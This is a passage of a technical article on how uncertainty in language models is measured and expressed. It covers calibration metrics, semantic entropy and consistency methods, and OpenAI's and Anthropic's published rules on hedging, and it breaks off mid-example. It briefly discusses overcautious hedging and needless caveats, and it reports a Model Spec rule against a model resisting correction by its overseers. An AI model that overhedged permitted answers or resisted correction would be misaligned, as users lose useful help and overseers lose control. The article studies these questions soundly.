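# How language models express uncertainty: estimation methods, surveys and the problem of ambiguity

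## Uncertainty, confidence and ambiguity in a language model's answers

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer one small piece at a time. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. Their answers are fluent whether they are right or wrong, so readers can't easily tell a solid answer from a guess by the prose alone. Uncertainty estimation, which many researchers prefer to call uncertainty quantification, tries to help by assigning a number to a model's uncertainty about its answer to an input.

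A language model may be unsure because it lacks a fact, because the question has two readings, or because the outcome is not settled yet, as with a coin that nobody has tossed. Researchers have separate terms for these situations but use the terms loosely, and the corresponding measures are easy to confuse.

### From token probabilities to answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model generates them. The model uses the prompt and the text it has written so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until it picks a special end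 token or reaches a length limit.

Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 comes up in about three draws out of ten. A temperature setting flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw. Because every later token depends on the earlier ones, one early draw can lead to a completely different answer.

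In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of lead author Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Token probabilities can estimate the probability that an answer is true quite well for multiple-choice questions, where one letter is the whole answer. They are less suitable for longer answers, partly because the same answer can be worded in several ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of France?", which a model can answer with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose these strings have probabilities 0.5, 0.3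 and 0.15. No single string has a probability above 0.5, yet the model answers Paris 95% of the time. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A sentence of twenty tokens at 0.95 each has a probability of only about 0.36, even though every token was likely.

Nakkiran and colleagues avoid the wording problem by sampling many answers, using a second language model to reduce each one to a short standard form, and counting the results. The share of samples with the most common meaning becomes the confidence in that meaning. This is an improvement because it gives a probability over meanings, but it measures how often the model would give the answer "Paris", not the probability that Paris is the capital of France. A model that has picked up a popular misconception from its training text may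 repeat it in nearly every sample, so the false answer could also get a confidence of 95%. Finding out whether an answer's frequency tracks its truth requires checking answers to many questions against the facts.

### Uncertainty belongs to the question, confidence to the answer

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, drew a distinction that later surveys repeat. Uncertainty is a property of the input: it describes how widely the model's possible answers to that input spread, and Lin and colleagues write it $U(x)$, with $x$ for the input. Confidence is a property of one particular answer $s$ to that input, so they write it $C(x, s)$. The usual measure of spread is entropy,

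$$U(x) = -\sum_{s} p(s \mid x)\,\log p(s \mid x),$$

which is zero when the model can give only one answer and grows as the probability spreads over more of them. For confidence the simplest choice is $p(s \mid x)$ itself, the product of the token probabilities.

A model can be equally confident in its answers to two questions but more uncertain about one of them. Suppose it answers one history question with "1947" in 60% of samples and "1949" in the other 40%, and answers another with "1947" in 60% of samples and each of four other years in 10%. Confidence in "1947" is 60% for both questions, but the entropy is 0.97 bits for the first and 1.77 bits for the second. Lin and colleagues found that confidence predicted whether a given response was correct better than the uncertainty of the question, which earlier work had often used for this purpose. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) note in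 *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* that much of the field treats uncertainty and lack of confidence as interchangeable, and for simplicity they mostly do so too.

"Confidence" is also ambiguous. It can mean the probability that a model assigns to an answer or the probability that the answer is correct. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, use the second definition, which is surely what a user wants to know. Other measures are attempts to estimate this probability. One simple method is to ask the model how sure it is and use the number or phrase it writes, called its verbalized confidence. But the model generates this text by the same process as the answer, so it can be wrong too. Shorinwa and colleagues show a model giving a wrong figure for the lowest temperature ever recorded in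 Antarctica and then putting its confidence at 100%. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) also reports that a model's stated confidence can differ between samples that agree on the answer.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if it agrees with accuracy, so that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Weather forecasting is the standard comparison: on the days when the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain on about 30% of them. Writing $f$ for the score and $Y = 1$ for a correct answer, the condition is

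$$P(Y = 1 \mid f = p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that the score can take. Now suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. The gap is 20 points and the model is overconfident. No single answer could have revealed this, since even a perfectly calibrated model gets one in ten of its 90% answers wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the gaps down to one figure. The recipe, familiar from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), sorts the answers into bins of equal width by confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_\ell$ by its share of the $n$ answers:

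$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{\ell} \frac{|B_\ell|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_\ell) - \mathrm{conf}(B_\ell)\bigr|.$$

If the model gives another 300 answers at 60% confidence and 180 of them are right, those 300 have no gap, and the ECE over all 400 answers is a quarter of 20 points, or 5 points. Confidence is still 20 points too high for the original 100 answers, a quarter of the total. The ECE also ignores the direction of the error because it uses the absolute value of the gap, as *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) points out. A model with 60% confidence and 80% accuracy gets the same ECE as one with 80% confidence and 60% accuracy, though a user would much prefer the underconfident model.

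Mbacke and colleagues observe that a constant score can be perfectly calibrated. If a model is right 70% of the time overall, attaching "70%" to every answer gives an ECE of zero, but the score is useless for deciding which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one. A perfect ranking gets 1, while the constant score gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

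A model can also rank its answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. For example, it might give two right answers with confidences of 99% and 98%, and two wrong answers with confidences of 97% and 96%. Every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But average confidence is 97.5% and accuracy is 50%, so the ECE is 47.5 points.

Engineers can often fix this second fault afterwards. Temperature scaling divides the raw score behind each probability by a constant, which they choose on labelled data to reduce the calibration error. For the four answers, a large constant would pull every confidence towards 50%, close to the true accuracy, without changing their order. Rescaling cannot fix a score that ranks answers badly, so Lin and colleagues treat an informative ranking as a prerequisite for discussing overconfidence. A system needs only a ranking to withhold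 the least confident tenth of its answers, but it needs a calibrated probability to weigh the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of no answer.

Language models are often well calibrated before the later stages of training. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four question sets, measuring confidence in an answer's meaning rather than its exact wording. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The proposed explanation is that training removes miscalibration that is easy to correct. If a base model were 70% confident on questions that it got right 60% of the time, moving some probability away from its most likely answers would improve its predictions of the training text, and training should make such a simple improvement. For this to work, the model must in effect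 be able to predict which answer it will give before it starts writing. Calibration was worse in their tests when models reasoned step by step, and also after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. The assistants people use have been through this later training, and many of them reason at length, so good calibration in a base model is weak evidence that the assistant built from it is well calibrated.

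### A missing fact, two cities and a coin

Statisticians divide uncertainty by its source. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, and more knowledge could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input or the world, as when an outcome depends on chance or a question has several valid answers, and more training data does not remove it. Shorinwa and colleagues give the seventh decimal place of the square root of 2 as an epistemic case (GPT-4o mini answered 6, but the correct digit is 5) and tomorrow's temperature as an aleatoric one. In a subtler example from Lin and colleagues, a model is asked in 2023 when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl. Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible answers, because the game took place in February 2018 but belongs to the 2017 season. Researchers dispute whether this split suits language models, but the surveys start from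 it.

Here are three prompts that a model might fail to answer with certainty:

- "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday?" The date exists and the model lacks it, so the uncertainty is epistemic. A helpful reply is "I don't know", perhaps with an offer to search, or "sometime in autumn" if the model has that much. Declining to answer in this way is abstention.
- "What are some popular colleges in Rochester?" There is a Rochester in New York and another in Minnesota. The model may have excellent information about both. OpenAI (2025) uses this prompt in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, and the reply it approves lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and invites the user to say if they meant a different Rochester.
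- "Will tomorrow's coin toss come up heads?" Nobody has this answer. The helpful reply is "it's fifty-fifty", which the model can give with complete confidence. "I don't know" would be true too, but it leaves out the odds.

The Rochester question is ambiguous because it has more than one reading. Missing detail can also make a question ambiguous, as when someone asks for "a good laptop" without giving a budget. Xia and colleagues follow the textbook scheme and class ambiguous prompts as aleatoric uncertainty, the same category as the coin. But a clarifying question would settle which Rochester the user meant, while nothing the user could be asked would settle the coin's outcome. Ambiguity also doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. Even if every sampled answer lists colleges in New York, so that the city never varies, the question still has two readings.

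Once the user has said "Minnesota", any remaining doubt is factual uncertainty, which is doubt about whether an answer is true when the question's meaning is fixed. A model with good data on New York and almost none on Minnesota could easily have both ambiguity and factual uncertainty to deal with. Asking which city the user meant would resolve only the ambiguity.

### Hallucination with and without doubt

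A model that doesn't know a person's birthday but supplies a date anyway has hallucinated. Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods, and mention a common alternative definition that covers any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. A definition that covers both is a fluent output that is false or unsupported, given with or without signs of doubt. The definition includes outputs without signs of doubt because hallucination doesn't always reflect uncertainty, though the birthday example does suggest uncertainty, since the model gave three different dates in three attempts.

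Language models can be highly certain of a wrong answer even when they are able to answer the question correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) tested this using only trivia questions that a model answered correctly and consistently, under both greedy decoding and repeated sampling. It put a short piece of text before each question, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and collected the cases where the model now answered wrongly. It measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, that token's lead over the runner-up, and the spread of meanings across sampled answers. It set the threshold between certain and uncertain where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of these hallucinations counted as certain, and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) later put the range at 9% to 43%.

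Those percentages call for some caution, partly because the models were small open ones with at most 27 billion parameters. One of the added texts also casts the model as the weaker of two students and says that guessing is better than leaving a blank, so the model may have given some wrong answers because it was playing that role. The child's request contains no such hint, but it also led to confident errors.

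*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* also found many correct answers with low certainty, on questions the model had already shown it could answer. A filter that discards low-certainty answers would therefore lose some correct answers and keep the confident errors. A model can also express uncertainty without stating anything false. Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid response, so a model that always gave it would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use.

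## What developers' published rules ask models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on how much their models should hedge. Hedging every sentence would be tiresome, but without any hedging a model would present its guesses as facts. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, and Anthropic's are in its constitution, a long document on the character and conduct of its Claude models.

Both companies train their models towards these documents, and both warn that the models fall short. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec is a target, usually up to three months ahead of the models' current behaviour. Training lags behind revisions and sometimes accidentally teaches the wrong behaviour. It also can't cover every situation, and a model may behave well in training for reasons that don't carry over to new cases. OpenAI adds that calibrated expression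 of uncertainty often needs its own training techniques. The rules are therefore better evidence of what developers want than of how their models behave.

### When to voice doubt

In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, under the heading "Express uncertainty", OpenAI told its models to voice doubt when doing so would, or should, change what the user does. By this test, a model can usually leave out slight doubt about a film's release year, but it must mention the same doubt about a drug dose, even to a user who would take the drug regardless.

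OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A hedge is a word or phrase that signals doubt, such as "probably" or "I think".

The ranking gives an order but no distances, and a model would need the distances to know when to hedge. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 4, 3, 0, −1 and −5 points, and the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right. The expected scores are

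$$\text{confident: } 4p - 5(1-p) = 9p - 5, \qquad \text{hedged: } 3p - (1-p) = 4p - 1, \qquad \text{no answer: } 0.$$

The model should say nothing when its confidence is below 25%, hedge between 25% and 80%, and answer flatly above 80%. If mistakes are more harmful, so that a hedged wrong answer loses 6 points and a flat one loses 20, the thresholds rise to about 67% and 93%. This fits OpenAI's request for more caution and more explicit doubt when the stakes are high. But values of 4, 1, 0, −4 and −5 keep the same order and make hedging never the best choice. The model should then answer flatly above about 56% and otherwise say nothing. The ranking therefore leaves much to the model's judgement, or to whatever its training happened to reward.

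This assumes the model has a usable estimate of $p$, which the guideline can't supply. A model sure of a misconception would follow the rule correctly and still give a confident wrong answer, the worst outcome on the list.

OpenAI preferred that models hedge with conversational phrases rather than percentages by default. "I think it's 1947" reads more naturally than "I am 70% confident that it's 1947", but it is harder to check, because computing a calibration error for "I think" requires first deciding what percentage it stands for.

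The default is easy to override. OpenAI gives every rule in the Spec a level of authority, and even hints from context can override rules at the lowest level, "guideline". For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate voice implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, places both "Express uncertainty" and the rule on clarifying questions at this level in the February 2025 edition. Only an explicit instruction can override the rule on truthfulness. A user can therefore get a percentage by asking for one, but someone who wants a one-line answer might also lose a useful hedge without realising it.

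### Five causes of doubt

OpenAI listed five causes of uncertainty in the same guideline:

- gaps in the model's knowledge or faults in its reasoning
- information that has gone out of date
- unclear intent or instructions from the user
- questions that the world gives no definite answer to
- predictions about the future

The first two are epistemic, the third is ambiguity, and the last two are mostly aleatoric. Ambiguity is listed as though it were one more reason to hedge.

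One of the guideline's examples is a request for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin". MD5 is a standard procedure that turns any text into a string of 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. Any computer can calculate the hash almost instantly, but a language model without such a tool would have to carry out a long chain of exact arithmetic, and it could easily produce 32 characters that look right but aren't. In the approved reply, the model admits its doubt. A hedged guess would be useless because there are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible strings and a nearly correct one is worthless. Asking the user a question wouldn't help either, because the request has only one reading and one right answer.

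### When to guess and when to ask

The October 2025 edition had a separate guideline for unclear requests, on stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions. When a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the approved reply is to state a guess and invite a correction. When a user asks about the Giants' roster, it is to ask which team they mean, because a New York football team and a San Francisco baseball team are both called the Giants.

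Both questions have two readings, so ambiguity alone can't explain the different treatment. The difference probably depends on how likely each reading is and how much trouble a wrong guess causes. If four in five people who ask about Rochester mean the city in New York, a guess that states its assumption answers most of them immediately. The rest have to send one more message, as they would have if the model had asked first. If users split evenly between the two Giants, a guess gives half of them a long list of the wrong players. Context could change which response is better. A user who has been talking about baseball all afternoon almost certainly means the baseball team, and a clarifying question would only annoy them.

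Knowing more about the teams wouldn't settle which one the user meant, though it would remove the doubt about the hash. OpenAI therefore separated the responses to uncertainty more clearly than its causes. It lists unclear intent among the reasons for uncertainty but puts the main remedy in the other guideline.

The introduction to the same edition came closer to separating ambiguity from factual uncertainty in its list of risks. Under "misaligned goals", OpenAI gave the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files, and it recommended clarifying questions as one protection. Under "execution errors", it described cases where the assistant understands the task but makes a mistake, such as giving an incorrect medication dose, and it recommended expressing uncertainty.

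### What changed in 2026

OpenAI has revised the Spec three times since then, in December 2025 and in August and October 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A question can also be flawed because its premise is false. A user who asks why a treaty collapsed in 1962, when it never collapsed, needs a correction rather than a confidence score for each proposed reason.

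The edition of 29 October 2026 is a larger reorganisation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a move to five underlying values, to help models use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. One value is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style.

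Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice, despite many line edits, so the general approach to uncertainty has probably survived. He reports that when a question is ambiguous, a model should cover all the readings if it can and seek clarification as needed. For a question about Rochester, that might mean a short list for each city of that name.

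Mowshowitz notes that the list of risks now has a single category, failures originating with GPT, in place of "misaligned goals" and "execution errors". He would have kept the old distinction, which was more useful for this subject. Deleting the wrong files and giving the wrong dose are both the model's failures, but asking the user a question could have prevented the first and probably would not have prevented the second.

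Two instructions can be ambiguous together even when each is clear by itself and no fact is missing. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) describes a new example in which a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. Placing the order straight away counts as a violation because it ignores the earlier request, and a flat refusal counts as one because it gives that request too much weight. In the approved reply, the model asks whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

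Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The difficult case here would be the tenth cake, after the user has confirmed nine exceptions. The user may have abandoned the resolution or may need the question more than ever, and a model can't learn which from one example.

The new edition has two further rules relevant to uncertainty. 日本時事新聞 reports that under the first, a model must keep what a user said separate from what it has inferred about them, and must not make unsupported claims about what it has saved, deleted or forgotten. Under the second, it must accept that its judgement can be wrong even when it is confident, and that this judgement doesn't override the legitimate decisions of the people responsible for overseeing it. A confident model therefore has reason to speak up through proper channels, but must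 not resist correction. The second rule seems well founded, because researchers have often found models certain of wrong answers.

### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic published in January 2026, includes "calibrated" among several terms that describe honesty. It says Claude's confidence in a claim should match the evidence and sound reasoning, even when this means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. Claude should also acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

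This combines two requirements, and a model can meet one without the other. The first is that confidence should fit the evidence, which is close to calibration in the statistical sense. The second is that wording should fit confidence, which researchers call faithful expression. A model that is 95% sure of a misconception and states it firmly meets only the second requirement. If it is 95% sure of a true answer but says "it might possibly be", it meets only the first. Finding out whether real models' hedges match their confidence requires experiments.

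OpenAI's test concerns the consequences of a mistake, while Anthropic's definition concerns whether the wording matches the model's confidence. A model might be 95% sure of a film's release year and 95% sure of a drug dose. If wording only has to match confidence, both answers can have the same light hedge or none. Under OpenAI's rule, the dose needs a more explicit warning because a mistake could hurt someone. In practice the difference may be smaller, since Anthropic's "when relevant" leaves room for stakes and the constitution covers avoiding harm at length elsewhere. But a warning that grows with the stakes can mislead readers who take the wording as a sign of confidence, because they will wrongly conclude that the model is less sure about the dose. A reply can avoid this by separating confidence from stakes, for instance by giving the dose plainly and adding that it's worth checking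 the label because a mistake would be dangerous.

OpenAI's default is for models to express uncertainty with conversational hedges, while Anthropic's definition of calibration doesn't specify whether to use numbers or words. A user of either company's models can ask for a percentage.

Both companies treat too much hedging as a fault. Askell and Carlsmith reject "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help, and they count deliberately vague answers as a breach of honesty when they are meant to avoid controversy or placate someone. They want Claude to ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous, but not to check in too often on simple tasks. OpenAI's ranking puts a right answer with a needless hedge in second place. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". These are opposite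 errors, as one would expect if the problem were a poor match between wording and confidence rather than simply too much caution.

The companies disagree more about method. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate judgement. As a reason, Askell and Carlsmith say that a model trained always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this doesn't help, might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person. Training a model to attach disclaimers to everything could plausibly teach it the same thing. They concede that judgement is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate. OpenAI relies more on written policies, partly because these give people a definite standard for measuring a model, though it also says that communicating uncertainty well will depend on broader skills as models become more autonomous.

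### Testing compliance with the Model Spec

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models against all of the Spec that applies to text. They divided it into 225 focus areas, each a clause that matters to the meaning. With help from models such as GPT-5, they wrote 596 short conversations to test these areas. Each conversation had a short rubric that defined compliance. A researcher reviewed every prompt and rubric, and the team checked the rubrics against human-labelled replies.

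The model under test replied to each conversation, and GPT-5 Thinking graded the reply from 1 to 7, five times over. A median grade of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. These are the overall results:

| Model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The rise from GPT-4o is large enough to take seriously, though Guo and Wolfe point out that some of it is expected because the Spec changed after the older models were trained. The small differences between the top models mean less, because the margin of error with 596 prompts is about three points either way on a score near 87%, and the highest-scoring model was also the grader. The checks against human labels reduce the concern that the grader was biased towards its own answers, but don't rule it out.

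The overall rates are weak evidence on doubt and clarifying questions because they combine these guidelines with rules on very different subjects, such as dangerous requests and a bot that may only reply in haiku. The suite averages fewer than three prompts per focus area, so one reply could greatly change the score for a single clause. Guo and Wolfe call the suite a low-resolution view and warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since they don't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. The prompts are also simple and everyday, while the decision to ask or guess is hardest in long tasks where the model is acting on someone's behalf.

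The format has a deeper limitation for "Express uncertainty". A grader can check whether a reply includes "I think" and judge whether a careful person would have hedged there, but it can't tell from one reply whether the model is right less often when it says "I think" than when it doesn't.

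## How the main methods compute an uncertainty score

To judge whether a model's "I think" is justified, we need a measure of uncertainty that doesn't depend on the hedge. Researchers have proposed well over a hundred such measures, and most belong to one of five families or combine several. Methods in different families require different amounts of access to the model. A chatbot's users often get only text, some providers also release token probabilities, and only people who run a model themselves can read the numbers inside the network.

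| Family | Access it needs | Cost for one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probability of each token | Almost nothing, or several more answers for an entropy |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few more tokens |
| Consistency | Text only | Often about ten more answers, plus comparisons |
| Semantic entropy | Text, ideally with token probabilities | The same |
| Hidden states | Values inside the network | Often very little, but usually after training on many questions |

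One example illustrates most of these methods. Suppose a model samples ten answers to "Where was Marie Curie born?" Seven mean Warsaw, which is correct, two mean Paris and one means Kraków.

### Token probabilities

For a multiple-choice question, a simple uncertainty score is one minus the probability of the most likely option. If the model gives the option "Warsaw" a probability of 70%, the score is 0.3. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* why this method doesn't carry over directly to free text. Free text has no fixed list of options, and the model produces a new probability distribution for every token instead of one for the whole answer.

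The usual substitute is the product of the token probabilities, or sequence likelihood, which programs compute by adding logarithms:

$$\log p(s \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x),$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th of the answer's $N$ tokens and $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. Longer answers get lower scores, so many researchers divide the sum by $N$. This is length normalisation, and it can overcorrect. Suppose the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.6 as a one-word answer. In "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", suppose that it gives each of the first five words 0.9 and "Warsaw" 0.6 again, with one token per word. The likelihood of the sentence is 0.35, but its normalised score, converted back to a probability, is 0.84. The model is equally unsure about the city in both answers, but five easy words have diluted the doubt.

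*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) notes that length normalisation has worked well in practice but has little theoretical justification. Using it means assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. Other methods give more weight to the tokens that carry the meaning. Xia and colleagues describe a 2024 method that uses BERT, a small language model, to set the weights, so "Warsaw" could count for much more than "born".

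Predictive entropy is the $U(x)$ from earlier, the entropy over all possible answers to a question, and nobody can compute it exactly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens, and the model would have to score each one. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, therefore estimated it from $M$ sampled sequences, dividing each log-probability by the length $L_m$ of its sequence:

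$$\hat{H}(x) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{1}{L_m}\log p(s^{(m)} \mid x).$$

This estimate comes from work on translation and speech recognition, before chatbots were common, but it became a standard baseline for language models. It is noisy with few samples, because unlikely sentences have large negative log-probabilities and can dominate the average. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) lists many recent variants. One of them, G-NLL, avoids sampling by using only the log-probability of the greedy answer.

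The typical failure of token probabilities is the one in the capital-of-France example, where doubt about wording looks like doubt about the answer.

### Asking the model about its answer

One way around the wording problem is to make the model judge an answer, so that all the doubt falls on a single token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a method of this kind called P(True). The model first produces an answer. A second prompt contains the question, the proposed answer and a request to say whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability of the token for "True":

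$$P(\text{True}) = p(\text{"True"} \mid x, s, \text{"Is the proposed answer true or false?"}).$$

The model need not write anything in this second step, so the cost is small. It does require token probabilities.

Kadavath and colleagues tested models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were better at judging their own answers. The task was still difficult because models tend to rate their own answers as plausible. Putting several worked examples in the prompt helped, mainly by improving calibration rather than the ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

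Showing the model many of its own samples before it judged one also helped. In the Marie Curie example, the second prompt would list all ten answers, and the two for Paris and one for Kraków might lower the model's confidence in Warsaw. This requires as much computation as a sampling method. Self-Assessment, a 2026 method described by Liang and colleagues, groups the samples by meaning and turns the meanings into a multiple-choice question. Warsaw, Paris and Kraków would become options A, B and C, and the probabilities of the three letters would give the score.

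Verbalized confidence is an even simpler method, in which the model states how sure it is. It works with any chatbot and adds only a few tokens. Xia and colleagues list three variants from 2023. The model can propose several answers with a confidence for each and keep the highest, state its confidence in a second turn after answering, or choose from a list of words such as "likely" instead of giving a number.

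Models are typically overconfident. Liang and colleagues describe several remedies that need no further training. T3 prompts the model to reconsider its answer, and DINCO (2026) makes it generate rival answers. For example, a model might state 90% confidence in Warsaw and, in a separate conversation, 60% in Paris. These add up to 150%, although the two cities can't both be right, and dividing by the total lowers Warsaw to 60%. The 90% figure alone could not reveal this inconsistency. However, a model can't generate the right answer as a rival if it has never encountered it.

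### Consistency between samples

Consistency methods measure how often the model repeats an answer across samples, rather than using its stated confidence. The simplest score, used by Nakkiran and colleagues, is the share of samples with the most common answer, which is 0.7 in the Marie Curie example. Another is the number of different answers divided by the number of samples, here 3/10. Some methods also use the share of the second most common answer, since 70% for Warsaw is more convincing if the next city has 2% than if it has 30%.

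These counts need a rule for when two answers agree. A more general score uses the average similarity between an answer $s$ and the $M$ samples:

$$C(x, s) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{sim}(s, s^{(m)}).$$

The choice of similarity measure matters a great deal. ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order and compares its length with the lengths of the texts. It gives "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie was born in Paris" a similarity of 0.83, since they share five of their six words. The one-word answer "Warsaw" and the full sentence about Warsaw get only 0.29. ROUGE-L can therefore rate two contradictory answers as much more similar than two answers that agree. Measures that compare meanings avoid most of this problem. For example, some use a second model to turn each answer into a list of numbers and then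 compare the lists.

Word counts can be enough for short answers and are very cheap. One module of *SelfCheck-Eval* pools the samples with the answer being scored, counts every word, and gives each word the probability

$$\hat{p}(t) = \frac{\mathrm{count}(t) + 1}{n + |V|},$$

where $n$ is the total number of words and $|V|$ the number of different ones. With one-word answers about Marie Curie, "Warsaw" gets 9/14, or 0.64, while "Kraków" would get 3/14, or 0.21. A further step adds together the probabilities of words with very similar meanings, so a synonym doesn't look like an unusual claim.

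Some methods paraphrase the question as well as resampling the answer. They can detect an answer that depends on how the question happens to be worded, which repeated sampling from a single prompt would miss. Xia and colleagues note that generating the additional answers takes most of the computation and comparing them takes little.

Minimum Bayes risk, a rule for choosing the answer with the lowest expected loss, gives one reason to treat agreement among samples as evidence that an answer is correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites 2025 work that uses this rule to connect confidence to consistency. Suppose the loss from giving answer $s$ when the right one is $s'$ is $1 - \mathrm{sim}(s, s')$. If the model's samples stand in for what the right answer might be, the expected loss from $s$ is one minus its average similarity to the samples. With a similarity of 1 for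 the same city and 0 otherwise, the expected loss is 0.3 for Warsaw, 0.8 for Paris and 0.9 for Kraków.

The calculation relies on the questionable assumption that the range of answers the model might give matches the range of answers that might be true. A misconception that appeared in all ten samples would have an expected loss of zero.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy also uses repeated sampling, but it groups answers that have the same meaning and measures the spread across the groups. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed it into the form that most later work uses. The calculation has three steps.

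1. The model samples $M$ answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. A program groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that each must be true if the other is. The program attaches the question to each answer first, because "Warsaw" by itself makes no claim and so entails nothing.
3. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group $c$ and takes the entropy over groups:

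$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x).$$

In practice the sums include only the sampled answers, so Farquhar and colleagues rescale the group probabilities to add up to 1. They also use length-normalised probabilities within the groups. The 2023 paper instead averaged $-\log p(c \mid x)$ over the groups with equal weight, so rare groups count as much as common ones. For groups with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, that average is 1.42, while the entropy is 0.80.

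A separate model decides whether one answer entails another. Kuhn and colleagues used a small classifier that labels a pair of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. They checked its grouping decisions against 300 they had labelled by hand, and the classifier was right about 93% of the time on one set of questions and 96% on another. Farquhar and colleagues preferred GPT-3.5 with a short prompt. Ten answers make 45 pairs, but the program only needs to compare each new answer with one member of each existing group. If all the Warsaw answers to the Marie Curie question come first, then Paris, then Kraków, 11 comparisons are enough.

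When token probabilities are unavailable, the discrete version uses the share of samples in each group as its probability. For the Marie Curie answers,

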